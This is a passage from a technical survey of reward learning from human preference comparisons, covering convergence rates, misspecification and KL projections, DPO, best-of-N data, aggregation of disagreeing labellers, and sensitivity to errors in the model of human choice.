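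This effect requires no new theory in the linear class. Directions in which the compared responses never differ add no noise and no measured error, so the d in d/n is the number of directions in which they do differ. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, prove a lower bound for sparse rewards that also depends on the rank of the compared feature differences rather than the total number of features.

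Pretraining could also help by providing features in which the reward is simple. A reward that looks very irregular as a function of the text may be smooth, or even linear, in a language model's features. If it is exactly linear in 4,096 of them, the squared error falls as 4,096/n, so ten times the data reduces it by 90%. If it is only approximately linear, some approximation error remains.

The evidence for reward models is indirect. Luo and colleagues cite theorems on low-dimensional data for ordinary regression and for transformers, the type of network behind language models, but they do not measure the dimension of any preference data. In their experiments, the reward depends only on one weighted sum of the sines of its ten inputs, which makes it much easier to learn than a typical smooth function of ten variables. Real rewards plausibly have some structure of this kind, but no theorem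 here establishes how much.

### A bound without a complexity measure

*A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead bounds the error in the network's parameters. Zhu and colleagues' earlier bound for nonlinear rewards includes a constant term that does not shrink as n grows. Chen and colleagues remove this term and, for large enough n, obtain a parameter error of order √(d/n), where d is the number of parameters. They say the result places no restriction on the complexity of the reward class.

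Other assumptions replace that restriction. The true reward must correspond to some parameter vector θ* in the class, and the reward must be a smooth function of the parameters, with bounded first and second derivatives. The parameters must also lie in a small enough ball, because the proof leads to a quadratic inequality in the parameter error that holds for both small and very large errors, and the small ball excludes the large ones. The number of parameters, itself a measure of complexity, also appears in the bound.

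The most restrictive assumption is that every small change to the parameters affects the reward gap of some compared pair. Formally, Chen and colleagues take the gradient of the gap with respect to the parameters, average its outer product with itself over all comparisons, and require the smallest eigenvalue of the resulting matrix to be positive. Each comparison adds a matrix of rank one, so the smallest eigenvalue is zero whenever there are more parameters than comparisons. It is also zero for standard ReLU networks of any size, because doubling the weights into a hidden unit and halving those out of it leaves the reward unchanged.

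Chen and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated running robot, using a reward model with 84 parameters. They left out the output layer's bias because it cancels from every reward gap and would have made the smallest eigenvalue zero. After training on 100 comparisons, the model ordered 73% of 10,000 pairs correctly. Adding 50 randomly chosen trajectories raised this to 77%, while adding 50 chosen to increase the smallest eigenvalue raised it to 96%. This is encouraging for data selection, but the result comes from a single small task, has no error bars, and used a known formula as the true reward.

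### Few near-ties

Decisions may improve quickly even while the reward error falls slowly. Luo and colleagues show this under a margin condition, which assumes that the share of prompts on which the best response beats some rival with a probability within t of 1/2 is at most a constant times t^(α/(1−α)). With α = 0 there is no restriction, with α = 1/2 the share is at most proportional to t, and as α approaches 1 near-ties disappear. Under this condition, the regret of always choosing the response with the highest fitted reward is at most of order E^(1/(3−2α)), where E is the squared reward error.

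With s = 2 and d = 4, the bound on E falls as n^(−1/4). Halving the regret bound would take 4,096 times as much data without the margin condition, but about 16 times as much when α is close to 1.

A short argument gives better exponents. If the policy loses g in true reward on a prompt by choosing the wrong response, the errors in the fitted rewards of the two responses must add up to at least g, so g² is at most twice the squared error on that prompt. For any threshold t, losses of at least t contribute at most 2E/t to the average regret, because g ≤ g²/t for each of them. Smaller losses can occur only on prompts with a margin below t, so they contribute at most t times the share of such prompts. Choosing t to balance the two contributions gives regret of order E^(1/(2−α)).

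| Near-ties | Regret bound of Luo and colleagues | Bound from the short argument | Reduction in the latter when E falls 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction (α = 0) | E^(1/3) | E^(1/2) | 10-fold |
| Share proportional to t (α = 1/2) | E^(1/2) | E^(2/3) | 22-fold |
| Almost none (α near 1) | E | E | 100-fold |

The margin condition of Luo and colleagues, which requires that few pairs be close to even, does not make E fall faster. If anything, it works against the assumption of Sun and colleagues that few pairs have a near-certain outcome. For a single pair of responses, too, a large gap makes the order easier to learn but the size of the gap harder to estimate. KL regularisation can also make regret fall faster, but through the penalty on the policy rather than through clearer labels.

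Luo and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they made some labels less clear, replacing the true preference probability with a random value between 0.4 and 0.6 for 10% to 80% of the comparisons. Regret rose with the share they replaced. However, the new probabilities did not depend on the reward, so the experiment combines ambiguous labels with wrong ones and does not isolate the effect of the margin condition.

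### Few relevant features

Learning is also faster when only a few features matter. Yao and colleagues study linear rewards in which at most k of the d weights are nonzero, and prove that the best possible squared gap error is of order k·log(d/k)/n instead of d/n. The logarithm appears because the learner doesn't know which k features matter, and the number of possible sets grows roughly as (d/k)^k. With 4,096 features of which 50 matter, k·log(d/k) is 220, so the error is about a nineteenth of what it would be without sparsity, ignoring constants.

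The method that achieves this rate has to try every set of k features, which is impossible at this size. A practical alternative adds a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, which pushes most of them to zero. Yao and colleagues prove that its error is of order k·log(d)/n under a condition on the correlations between features, and √(k·log(d)/n) without it. The second bound can be worse than the d/n rate, which doesn't use sparsity. With 300,000 comparisons, it is 0.037, while d/n is 0.014. It is smaller than d/n only below about 40,000 comparisons.

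In reported experiments, methods designed for sparsity also predicted preferences more accurately on language-model data. But whether the true reward is sparse depends on the features. A reward based on one human concept, such as factual accuracy, may still have thousands of nonzero weights if the network represents that concept across many coordinates.

### Labels without noise

In all these results the parameter error falls no faster than 1/√n, because labellers sometimes prefer the worse response. *Learning Parametric Distributions from Samples and Preferences* (Jourdan, Yüce and Flammarion, 2025) shows that noiseless labels can improve this to 1/n. In its setting, the learner sees pairs of samples from an unknown distribution, and each label shows which sample is more probable under that distribution.

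Suppose a normal distribution has variance 1 and an unknown mean θ*, which is in fact 0. The label marks the more probable of two samples, which is the one closer to θ*, so it tells us which side of their midpoint θ* is on. If the samples are −0.4 and 1.0, the label marks −0.4, so θ* must be below the midpoint, 0.3. If the next two are −0.9 and 0.5, the label marks 0.5, so θ* must be above −0.2. Together, the two labels place θ* between −0.2 and 0.3. A third pair, 0.6 and 1.6, has its midpoint at 1.1, so its label doesn't narrow this range.

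After n labels, the remaining interval runs from the nearest midpoint below θ* to the nearest one above it. The midpoints have a density of 0.56 at θ*, so on average the nearest one on each side is about 1/(0.56n) away and the interval is about 3.5/n long. Averaging the 2n samples and ignoring the labels gives an estimate with a standard error of 1/√(2n).

| Labelled pairs | Average length of the remaining interval | Standard error of the sample mean |
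|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.035 | 0.071 |
| 1,000 | 0.0035 | 0.022 |
| 10,000 | 0.00035 | 0.0071 |

The labels that shrink the interval come from nearly tied pairs, which Bradley–Terry noise affects most. Suppose two samples lie 1 apart and their midpoint is 0.01 from θ*. Their reward gap, the difference in log probability, is 0.01, and a Bradley–Terry labeller would choose correctly only 50.25% of the time.

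The rate also depends on the fitting method. An ordinary logistic fit to the noise-free labels converges only at 1/√n in this example, because it treats them as noisy evidence rather than strict limits on θ. Jourdan and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning Distributions from Samples and Qualities*, obtain the same speed-up when each sample has its own label, "good" if its probability density exceeds a threshold and "bad" otherwise. In that setting, a logistic fit to noise-free labels can converge to the wrong value. They also prove that no method can beat 1/n in general. Moving the parameter by a small distance t changes the labels of only a fraction of samples proportional to t, so until nt is around 1, there may be no label that distinguishes the two values.

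This rate would be hard to achieve with reward models. In the example, the same θ* determines both the samples and the preferences, so midpoints cluster around θ*. Jourdan and colleagues call this unrealistic for a fixed preference dataset and do not claim that their estimator applies directly to language-model training. For a linear reward, noise-free labels could determine the direction of θ but not its length, since θ and 2θ rank all responses identically. The faster rate also requires more data to help in high dimensions. For a normal distribution in d dimensions, their guarantee is of order d^(3/2)/n, which falls below the ordinary √(d/n) only when n exceeds d². With 4,096 dimensions, that takes about 17 million labelled pairs.

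Treating labels as strict limits is also fragile, because a single wrong label can rule out the true parameter. If 1% of labels are wrong at random, the chance that the true parameter agrees with all of 1,000 labels is about 1 in 23,000. Jourdan and Flammarion argue that a method that tolerates some violations might still achieve the 1/n rate, provided every label has the same chance of being wrong and that chance is below one half. The probability of each label would then still jump at the boundary between good and bad, and a jump is easier to locate than a gradual change.

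For human comparisons, the corresponding boundary is a tie, and a jump there seems unlikely. Sun and colleagues, drawing on psychological research, assume that labellers make more mistakes when two responses are close in value. If the error rate rises smoothly to one half at a tie, as in the Bradley–Terry model, there is no jump and the parameter error falls only as 1/√n. A jump could occur if the labels come from a fixed rule, such as a program that scores both answers and always prefers the higher score.

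## What does the fit converge to when the true reward lies outside the class?

If no function in the reward class reproduces the true preferences, the maximum likelihood fit converges to the KL projection instead of r* as comparisons accumulate. Halbert White established this for many kinds of statistical models in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (1982). For reward models, the projection depends on which pairs labellers compare as well as on what they prefer. Two developers with the same labellers and reward class can therefore learn opposite rewards if they use different pairs, however much data they collect.

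### From the log loss to the KL projection

Take one pair of responses. Let p be the true probability that a labeller prefers the first, and let q = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)) be the probability that a reward function r assigns to that choice. Over many labels for this pair, the average log loss of r is

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q) = H(p) + KL(p‖q).

H(p) is the entropy of the labels, −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). It measures how much labellers disagree with one another, and no choice of r can reduce it. The other term is the KL divergence, p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)), which is zero when q = p and positive otherwise. Averaging over the comparison distribution gives

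L(r) = constant + average of KL(p‖q) over the pairs that labellers compare.

Pukdee and colleagues state the result for preferences in this form. The fit minimises the loss on n comparisons, Lₙ, which approaches L as n grows. The fit therefore approaches the function that minimises the average KL divergence, provided there is only one such function and the class is reasonably well behaved. The Stanford lecture notes *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) derive White's general result in the same way. If the class contains r*, the smallest possible divergence is zero, and the limit gives the right probability for every pair that labellers compare.

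If the class does not contain r*, the limit is a compromise between pairs. In a linear class, the derivative of L is zero when

average of (q − p) · (difference in features) = 0,

with one such equation for each feature. The errors in the predicted probabilities have to cancel out across pairs, but they can be large on every single pair. With a separate score for each item, the equations require each item's predicted number of wins to equal its actual number.

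The fit weights each pair by its share of the comparisons, so a pair that makes up 10% of them has ten times the weight of one that makes up 1%. Pairs whose preference probability p is near 0 or 1 also count for less, because for small errors KL(p‖q) is about p(1 − p)/2 times the squared error in the reward gap. So the KL projection usually isn't the member of the class with the smallest squared reward error.

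### A reward that depends only on length

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. A is short and correct, B is long and correct, and C is long and wrong, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 0. Labellers follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so they prefer B to A 73% of the time and C to A 12% of the time. The reward class contains only functions of length, which assign a reward of 0 to short responses and w to long ones.

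For both kinds of pair, the model predicts that the long response wins with probability σ(w). The fit therefore sets σ(w) equal to the overall share of comparisons that the long response wins, which depends on the mix of pairs.

| Share of A–B pairs (the rest are A–C) | How often the long response wins | Limit of w |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 73% | 1.00 |
| 75% | 58% | 0.31 |
| 62% | 50% | 0.00 |
| 50% | 43% | −0.30 |
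| 25% | 27% | −0.98 |
| 0% | 12% | −2.00 |

The labellers' preferences are the same in every row, but the model learns to reward length when most pairs are A–B and to penalize it when most are A–C. Both results accurately describe the data, since w reflects how often long answers beat a short correct one. If the developer draws the pairs from the reference policy, the share of A–B pairs in the table is the share of long answers that are correct. A newer policy that makes fewer mistakes in its long answers could therefore change w from negative to positive.

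Minimising the squared error in the reward gaps would give w = −0.5 for the even mix instead of −0.30, and w would change sign at 67% A–B pairs instead of 62%. The log loss gives less weight to the gap of 2 between A and C because the outcome of that comparison is more certain. The two criteria nearly agree when all preferences are close to even. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves that the limit is then approximately a least-squares fit to the log-odds of the preferences, with each pair weighted by how often labellers compare it.

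Standard errors do not reveal the problem, because they measure the likely distance from the fit to the KL projection. With 10,000 comparisons, the standard error of w is about 0.02. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.34 to −0.26 for the even mix and from 0.28 to 0.35 for the mix with 75% A–B pairs. The two estimates have opposite signs, yet each is about 15 standard errors from zero. A million comparisons would only narrow the intervals around the same two values.

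The usual formula for the standard error is right here because the two responses in every pair differ in length by the same amount. White pointed out that misspecification generally invalidates both this formula and the standard significance tests. The Stanford notes give a common replacement, the sandwich estimator, which estimates the variance of the gradient from the data instead of deriving it from the model. This corrects the width of the confidence interval, but the interval is still centred on the projection.

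A Bayesian fit has the same limit. *The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) infers from a user's choices how much weight the user gives each of several known rewards. It shows that the posterior concentrates on the weights with the lowest expected log loss, whether or not the choice model is correct. In the length example, the posterior would narrow around −0.30 for the even mix.

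The model also cannot distinguish B from C, because every function in the class gives them the same score. Labellers would prefer B 95% of the time, but the model predicts 50% for any w. Adding a million B–C comparisons would not change w. The only sign of the error would be the average log loss on those pairs, which would stay at 0.69, compared with 0.19 for the true reward.

Even that sign is hard to interpret without knowing the true reward. With the even mix, the model always predicts that the short response wins and is right 57% of the time, while r* would be right 81% of the time. A developer who sees only the 57% can't tell whether the class is too small or the labellers disagree a lot. Collecting several labels for the same pair would help, because the developer could then estimate p directly and see how low the loss could go.

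Real reward models also learn cues of this kind. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) studies a reward model trained on Skywork-Reward-Preference, a public preference dataset. The model relies on surface features that predict the preferred response in that dataset. To remove this bias, the paper reweights each training pair and retrains the model, which amounts to changing the comparison distribution.

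### When the policy is the reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and fits the policy itself to the comparisons. It treats β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) as the reward of response y, where π is the policy being trained, π_ref is the reference policy and β controls how far π moves from π_ref. The reward class is the set of rewards that some available policy can express. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) prove in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that DPO also converges to a KL projection weighted by how often each pair appears.

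They give an example with three responses whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The policy starts out uniform and has a single parameter, which can raise the first response's probability only by lowering the second's. The rewards it can express are therefore α, −α and 0. If nearly all comparisons are between the first and third responses, the fit matches their true gap of 1 by setting α close to 1. This ranks the first response above the second, although the second is the best of the three. Training then makes the best response less likely, and the average true reward falls below that of the untrained policy.

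If nearly all comparisons are between the first two responses, α is close to −0.5 and the order is right. If the data contain only these two kinds of pair, the sign of α flips when a third of the comparisons are between the first two, by the same calculation as in the length example.

Gopalan and colleagues assume unlimited data from labellers who follow the Bradley–Terry model, perfect optimisation, and a reference policy that produces each response a third of the time, so neither noise nor poor coverage explains this failure. They note that the usual two-stage method would have raised the average reward here if its reward model had learned r* accurately. A separate reward model helps only if its own class is large enough. The example is deliberately extreme, since language models have billions of parameters, but that is still far fewer than the number of possible responses.

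### Pairs built from several drafts

Developers often choose pairs of responses by a method that determines what the model learns. A common method draws N responses to a prompt, marks the best as preferred and pairs it with one of the others. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) derives what the fit converges to for several versions of this method.

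In the simplest version, the rejected response is a separate draw from the same policy. It is sometimes better than the best of the N, so the data contain some reversed pairs. The preferences then fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and with an unrestricted class the learned reward is

log(probability of y as the best of N / probability of y in a single draw) + constant.

If no single response is common, this is close to (N − 1)·log F, where F is the share of the policy's responses that are no better than y. The true reward affects F only through how it ranks responses. The gap in learned reward between a median response and one at the 90th percentile is therefore 0.6 for N = 2 and 4.1 for N = 8, whether their true rewards differ by 0.01 or by 10.

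The learned reward keeps responses in their true order but distorts the gaps between them. With N = 2, the gap between the 1st and 10th percentiles is 2.3, while the gap between the 90th and 99th is 0.1. The gaps also depend on the policy that supplies the drafts, because the gap between two responses grows with the share of drafts that fall between them in quality.

In practice, the rejected response is usually either a random one of the same N drafts or the worst of them. The preferred response is then always the better one, so the labels contain no noise. With an unrestricted class, the loss keeps falling as the gaps grow, so the fit has no finite limit. A bounded class gives it one, and both ways of choosing the rejected response then minimise the same loss over different distributions of comparisons. As N grows, their limits approach those of the corresponding versions with independent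 draws. The bound on the average squared difference in gaps falls as 1/(N − 1) when the rejected response is random and exponentially in N when it is the worst.

### When even separate scores get the order wrong

If every response has its own score, features no longer limit which rewards the model can express. The fitted scores can still depend on the choice of pairs if the preferences do not follow the Bradley–Terry model, for example because labellers notice some differences more easily than others.

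The effect is easiest to analyse when labellers compare all pairs equally often. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) prove in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* that the limit then ranks items by their average win rate. This follows from the condition that each item's predicted wins equal its actual wins. When every item faces the same opponents, an item with a higher score has more predicted wins, so it must also have more actual wins.

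Ranking by average win rate can put the wrong response first, as an example from Xing shows. Suppose labellers prefer the best of three responses to the middle one 60% of the time, the best to the worst 60% of the time, and the middle to the worst 88% of the time. The majority is right for every pair. But the average win rate is 60% for the best response and 64% for the middle one, so the fit ranks the middle one first. The order would be right if comparisons between the best and middle responses made up more than about 42% of the total, with the rest split evenly between the other two pairs.

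Here the middle response does much better against the worst one than the best response does. If a better item does at least as well as a worse one against every opponent, comparing all pairs equally often recovers the true order. Tang and colleagues show that comparing some pairs more often than others can still produce a wrong order in that case, even with unlimited data. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs a related example with four responses in two groups. The average log-odds of the preferences favour one group, but the reward fitted in the limit of unlimited data is lower on average for that group.

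Defining the target differently can remove its dependence on data collection. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) first estimates the preference probability for every pair of language models, then combines the estimates by a fixed rule, such as the average win rate or an equally weighted projection. The target is then the same whichever pairs labellers see, as long as every pair has some chance of selection and selection does not depend on the outcome. The target still depends on the choice of rule. In the three-response example, both of these rules put the middle response first.

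### A test with a known projection

Pukdee and colleagues tested the projection result in the same 16-item synthetic setting they used to study margins and connectivity. To get preferences that violate the Bradley–Terry model but have a projection they could calculate, they started with Bradley–Terry preferences and added cycles. In each cycle of three responses, they raised the probability that the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first. They chose the sizes of the changes so that each response gained as many wins against one opponent as it lost against the other. This kept each response's total wins the same, so the projection was still the original reward r*.

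They then trained the same small neural network on both kinds of data. The table shows the root mean square distance from the learned reward to r* and the average error in the predicted preference probabilities, over five runs.

| Comparisons n | Distance, Bradley–Terry data | Distance, data with cycles | Probability error, Bradley–Terry data | Probability error, data with cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
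| 128 | 0.242 | 0.253 | 0.069 | 0.102 |
| 512 | 0.245 | 0.245 | 0.069 | 0.100 |
| 2,048 | 0.191 | 0.210 | 0.054 | 0.092 |
| 8,192 | 0.152 | 0.150 | 0.043 | 0.081 |
| 32,768 | 0.102 | 0.103 | 0.029 | 0.072 |
| 131,072 | 0.098 | 0.073 | 0.028 | 0.066 |

The distance falls in much the same way with and without cycles, so the cycles did not stop the fit from approaching the projection. At the largest n, the distance is lower with cycles than without them, but the probability error is higher, at 0.066 compared with 0.028. No reward function can reproduce a cycle, so part of the 0.066 will remain however much data the network is trained on.

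The experiment does not show exactly how large that part is, because the error was still falling at the largest n. Over the last four rows, the probability error with cycles falls almost in a straight line as the distance falls. Extending the line to a distance of zero gives an error of about 0.05, so the floor probably lies between 0.05 and 0.066.

The distances also fall more slowly than 1/√n. At that rate, increasing n about 1,000-fold should reduce them by a factor of 32, but they fell by factors of 2.5 and 3.5. The test supports the theorem about what the fit converges to, but not any particular rate. The misspecification here is also mild, since the cycles leave the projection equal to r*. In the length example, the projection itself is wrong, so getting closer to it does not help.

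## What if people do not choose as the model assumes?

A larger reward class does not help if the preferences themselves break the Bradley–Terry assumption. Pukdee and colleagues give an exact condition for when the assumption holds. Comparisons fit the model if and only if each response y to a prompt has a positive number h(y) such that, for every pair that labellers compare,

odds of preferring y to y′ = h(y)/h(y′).

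The odds are p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of the preference, and the reward of y is log h(y).

The odds around any closed loop of responses therefore multiply to 1, because every h appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator. Suppose labellers prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 60% of the time. Both odds are 1.5, so the odds of A over C must be 2.25, a preference of 69%. If labellers instead prefer C to A 60% of the time, the product around the loop is 3.4, and no rewards can reproduce all three rates. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the fitted model gives all three responses the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair.

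Preferences can violate the condition without forming a cycle. If labellers prefer A to C only 60% of the time, the majority still ranks the responses A, B, C, but the product is 1.5 instead of 1. Real preferences will almost never satisfy every such condition exactly, so it matters how much harm a violation does.

A developer can guarantee that comparisons fit the assumed choice model by controlling where the responses come from, as with the independent best-of-N draws described earlier. Pukdee and colleagues prove that this works for independent draws from any two fixed distributions, such as the outputs of a strong and a weak language model. A response that the strong model gives 3% of the time and the weak model 1% of the time has a reward of log 3, or about 1.1. But this reward measures which model is more likely to have written the text. Human preferences affect it only through the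 developer's belief that the strong model's answers are better.

### When people disagree

A group of people can have cyclic preferences even if each person is consistent. Suppose a third of labellers rank three responses A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A.

Pooling labels from people with different rewards can also break the model, even when each person follows it. Suppose half of the labellers have rewards of 4, 0 and 0 for A, B and C, and the other half have rewards of 4, 4 and 0. The pooled labels favour A over B 74% of the time and B over C 74% of the time. A single set of rewards fitted to those two figures would predict that labellers favour A over C 89% of the time, but the true figure is 98%.

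A more serious problem can arise when the fit is perfect. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B by 1 unit of utility, 40% prefer B to A by 10 units, and everyone votes for the response they prefer. A wins 60% of the votes, so its fitted reward is higher by ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41. But B's mean utility is higher by 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.4. The Bradley–Terry model reproduces the vote shares exactly, so neither the log loss nor more data would reveal the problem.

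Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, treat this as a case of hidden context, meaning anything that affects a label but is not an input to the reward model, such as the labeller's identity or the instructions they followed. As Tang and colleagues also found, fitting a separate score to each response ranks the responses by average win rate if all pairs are compared equally often. Voting theory calls this the Borda count.

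Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the Borda count of a response y is its average percentile, meaning the share of responses that a person likes less than y, averaged over people. A response that ruins someone and one that slightly annoys them count the same if they are at the same percentile of that person's ranking. In their hypothetical example, a college-admissions chatbot learns to leave out information about a grant for low-income students, because most of its users have high incomes and would rather read something else.

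Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the ranking does match mean utility when individual deviations from the mean are independent and have the same well-behaved distribution for every response. They also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by mean utility, even from unlimited comparisons. The example above shows why. If the 40% preferred B by only 1 unit, the votes would be the same, but mean utility would favour A by 0.2.

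They tested the theory on synthetic options numbered from 0 to 1. An option *a* below 0.8 was worth *a* to everyone, while an option above 0.8 was worth 2*a* to half of the people and nothing to the rest, so every option's mean utility was *a*. By the definition above, the Borda count rises to 0.9 just below the threshold and drops to 0.45 just above it, and the fitted rewards followed the Borda count closely. The option with the highest mean utility has a Borda count of 0.55, the same as an option with less than half its mean utility.

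They also trained reward models on HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which labellers judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. They tested the models on jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer above a safe one on 52% of these prompts, compared with 4% for the model trained on the harmlessness labels and 25% for the model trained on both. This shows that pooling the labels hid a conflict between the two goals, but it doesn't test the Borda formula, because many ways of averaging two goals would give a figure in between.

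Siththaranjan and colleagues detected the conflict by training a reward model that predicts a distribution of scores for each response, then measuring how much of the variation in scores the text explained. The text explained 89% of the variation for the helpfulness data, 77% for the harmlessness data and 53% for the combined data.

Mean utility is a debatable target because it requires a common unit for different people's preferences. It also gives extra weight to the people with the most extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous. The Borda count limits that influence, but it also rewards strategic answers. A labeller who wants A to beat B can lower B's win rate by ranking it last, below responses they like less.

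### How much utility can be lost

Noisy labels contain some information about the strength of preferences. If both groups in the 60–40 example chose according to the Bradley–Terry model, with a gap of 1 for the 60% and 10 for the 40%, B would win 56% of the votes, because the 60% would often vote against their weak preference while the 40% would almost never vote against their strong one. If everyone were more consistent, as though all the gaps were twice as large, A would win again with 53%.

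Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how much utility this partial information can save. Each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and the person chooses by the Bradley–Terry model with reward gaps equal to β times the utility gaps. The largest possible reward gap is therefore β. The distortion of a method is the highest average utility that any allowed policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy that the method produces, in the worst case and with unlimited comparisons. The bounds depend on

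D = (β/2) · (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)),

which is 1.08 for β = 1, 2.5 for β = 5 and 5.0 for β = 10.

| Method | Distortion without a KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, with one comparison per person | At least D | At least D |
| Nash learning | D | D |
| RLHF | More than D, at most D² | Can grow exponentially with β |

The lower bound comes from a population whose votes split 50–50 on every pair of responses. Take β = 5 and suppose 2.5% of people get a utility of 1 from one special response and 0 from the others. Everyone else gets 0.01 from each ordinary response and 0 from the special one. The minority's strong preference for the special response offsets everyone else's weak preference against it. The special response has 2.5 times the average utility of any other, but no method can identify it from one comparison per person. If each person makes several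 comparisons, a method could in principle look for patterns within a person's answers, but the bound still applies to RLHF and Nash learning.

Nash learning looks for a policy that no other allowed policy beats more than half the time. For utilities between 0 and 1, the logistic curve is close enough to a straight line that a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons with another has at least 1/D of the other's average utility. The Nash policy is therefore guaranteed at least 1/D of the best allowed policy's average utility. The RLHF proof has to use the straight-line approximation twice, which gives 1/D² instead. With finite data, both guarantees have an additional error that falls as 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors.

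The exponential case needs an unusual comparison distribution. Take β = 10 and three responses, a, b and c. For 0.02% of people, b has a utility of 1 and the others have 0. For everyone else, c has a utility of 1, a has 0.1 and b has 0. If c appears 30,000 times as often as a or b, the fitted rewards for a and b depend almost entirely on how often each beats c. Because b beats c 0.025% of the time and a does so 0.022% of the time, b gets the higher reward. Suppose the reference policy almost never produces c and the KL limit keeps it rare. RLHF then chooses b, with an average utility of 0.0002, when a would have given 0.1.

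Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion can even be unbounded for a fixed β if the two responses in a pair are not independent draws. But these results rely on comparisons that differ greatly from what the reference policy produces. They don't show how bad RLHF can be under a KL limit when labellers compare the reference policy's own responses.

A policy can do better if it knows something about the user. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) achieves the factor D for every group in a list at once, even when the groups overlap, from one comparison per person. The error from finite data falls as one over the square root of the number of people sampled from the group. The factor approaches 1 if nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite response and the KL limit allows the policy to choose it. In an experiment with human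 ratings of four coffees, distortion in the worst-off group averaged 1.08, against 1.28 for Nash learning. The comparisons were simulated from the ratings, so the experiment shows the benefit of knowing the group but does not test how people choose.

### Near-duplicate responses

Asking people to choose among more than two responses can make the problem worse. The Plackett–Luce model assumes that the relative odds of choosing any two responses stay fixed whatever else is offered, which fails for near-duplicates. In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) give the example of asking which pet someone prefers. If "dog" and "cat" are equally popular, adding "feline" should split the cat lovers' votes and leave "dog" at a half, but the model predicts a third for each answer.

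The same mistake can reverse a learned reward. Suppose labellers choose the best of four answers, one short and three detailed, and 70% of them prefer detailed answers but don't mind which. Each detailed answer then wins 23% of the time and the short one 30%, so the fitted reward is 0.25 higher for the short answer. If it were fitted to pairwise comparisons of the same answers, it would be 0.85 higher for the detailed ones. Xu and colleagues found this reversal with real text when each question had one response from GPT-3.5, which was usually concise, and three from GPT-4. The fitted reward was higher for GPT-3.5 even when a large majority of annotators preferred GPT-4. Xu and colleagues note that the flaw is not pronounced in the usual method of fitting a reward to pairs and then optimising it.

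### Small errors in the model of the human

The violations discussed so far have been large. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) ask whether a nearly correct model of human choice is good enough for inferring rewards. They study learning from demonstrations, where the learner watches what a person does and picks the reward parameters θ that make those actions most probable. This requires a human model, which is a formula for the probability of each action given θ. Bradley–Terry plays the same role for comparisons.

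Their negative result is that an arbitrarily small error in the human model can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a higher θ makes numbers near 1 more rewarding. The person behaves as the learner assumes, except that when θ is below 0.001, they are a billion times as likely as the model predicts to pick a number in a tiny interval around 1. A learner who sees the person pick 1 infers that θ is close to 1, but with the correct model would infer that it is close to 0. Narrowing the interval makes the KL divergence between the two models as small as we like without changing either inference.

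Such data would be very rare, though. If the KL divergence is 0.0001, the two models' probabilities for any event differ by at most 0.7 percentage points, so the person would hardly ever pick a number in the tiny interval. Hong and colleagues call the construction adversarial and unlikely in practice.

Their positive result requires the log probability of every action to be strongly concave in θ, with curvature at least c. Then

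expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) · (average KL divergence between the person's behaviour and the human model).

Because the left side is squared, halving the bound on the error itself requires reducing the KL divergence to a quarter of its value. The bound also leaves out estimation error, because it compares the inferred θ with the estimate the correct model would give from the same data.

The published proof averages one term over the wrong distribution of actions, but with unlimited data a shorter argument gives the same bound. Let ε be the KL divergence on the right. At the true θ, the average log loss exceeds the entropy of the person's behaviour by exactly ε. No θ can have a loss below that entropy, so the loss at the true θ is at most ε above the minimum. By the curvature condition, this gap is at least c/2 times the squared distance between the true θ and the θ that minimises the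 loss, so the squared distance is at most 2ε/c.

The condition can fail in simple settings. Hong and colleagues give a small grid in which moving up is the best action when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not in between. The condition holds for pairwise comparisons, but c is the smallest value of p(1 − p), so the guarantee is weak when reward gaps are large. Suppose labellers follow the Bradley–Terry model except that they answer 1% of comparisons by tossing a coin. The fitted model then estimates a true gap of 1 as 0.99 but a true gap of 10 as 5.3, even though the KL divergence in the second case is only 0.02.

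In experiments by Hong and colleagues, small errors in the human model never caused large errors in the inferred reward. In three grid worlds, they simulated people who underestimated randomness or were too short-sighted. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, they simulated people who misunderstood the physics or had too little practice. They also recorded ten real players, who tended to crash because they did not allow properly for gravity, and trained a policy to imitate them. The reward error fell steadily as the assumed human model moved from near-optimal play towards this policy. These results are encouraging, but each task had only one unknown reward parameter, so there were few ways for the inference to go wrong.

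### Does any violation make the data requirement jump?

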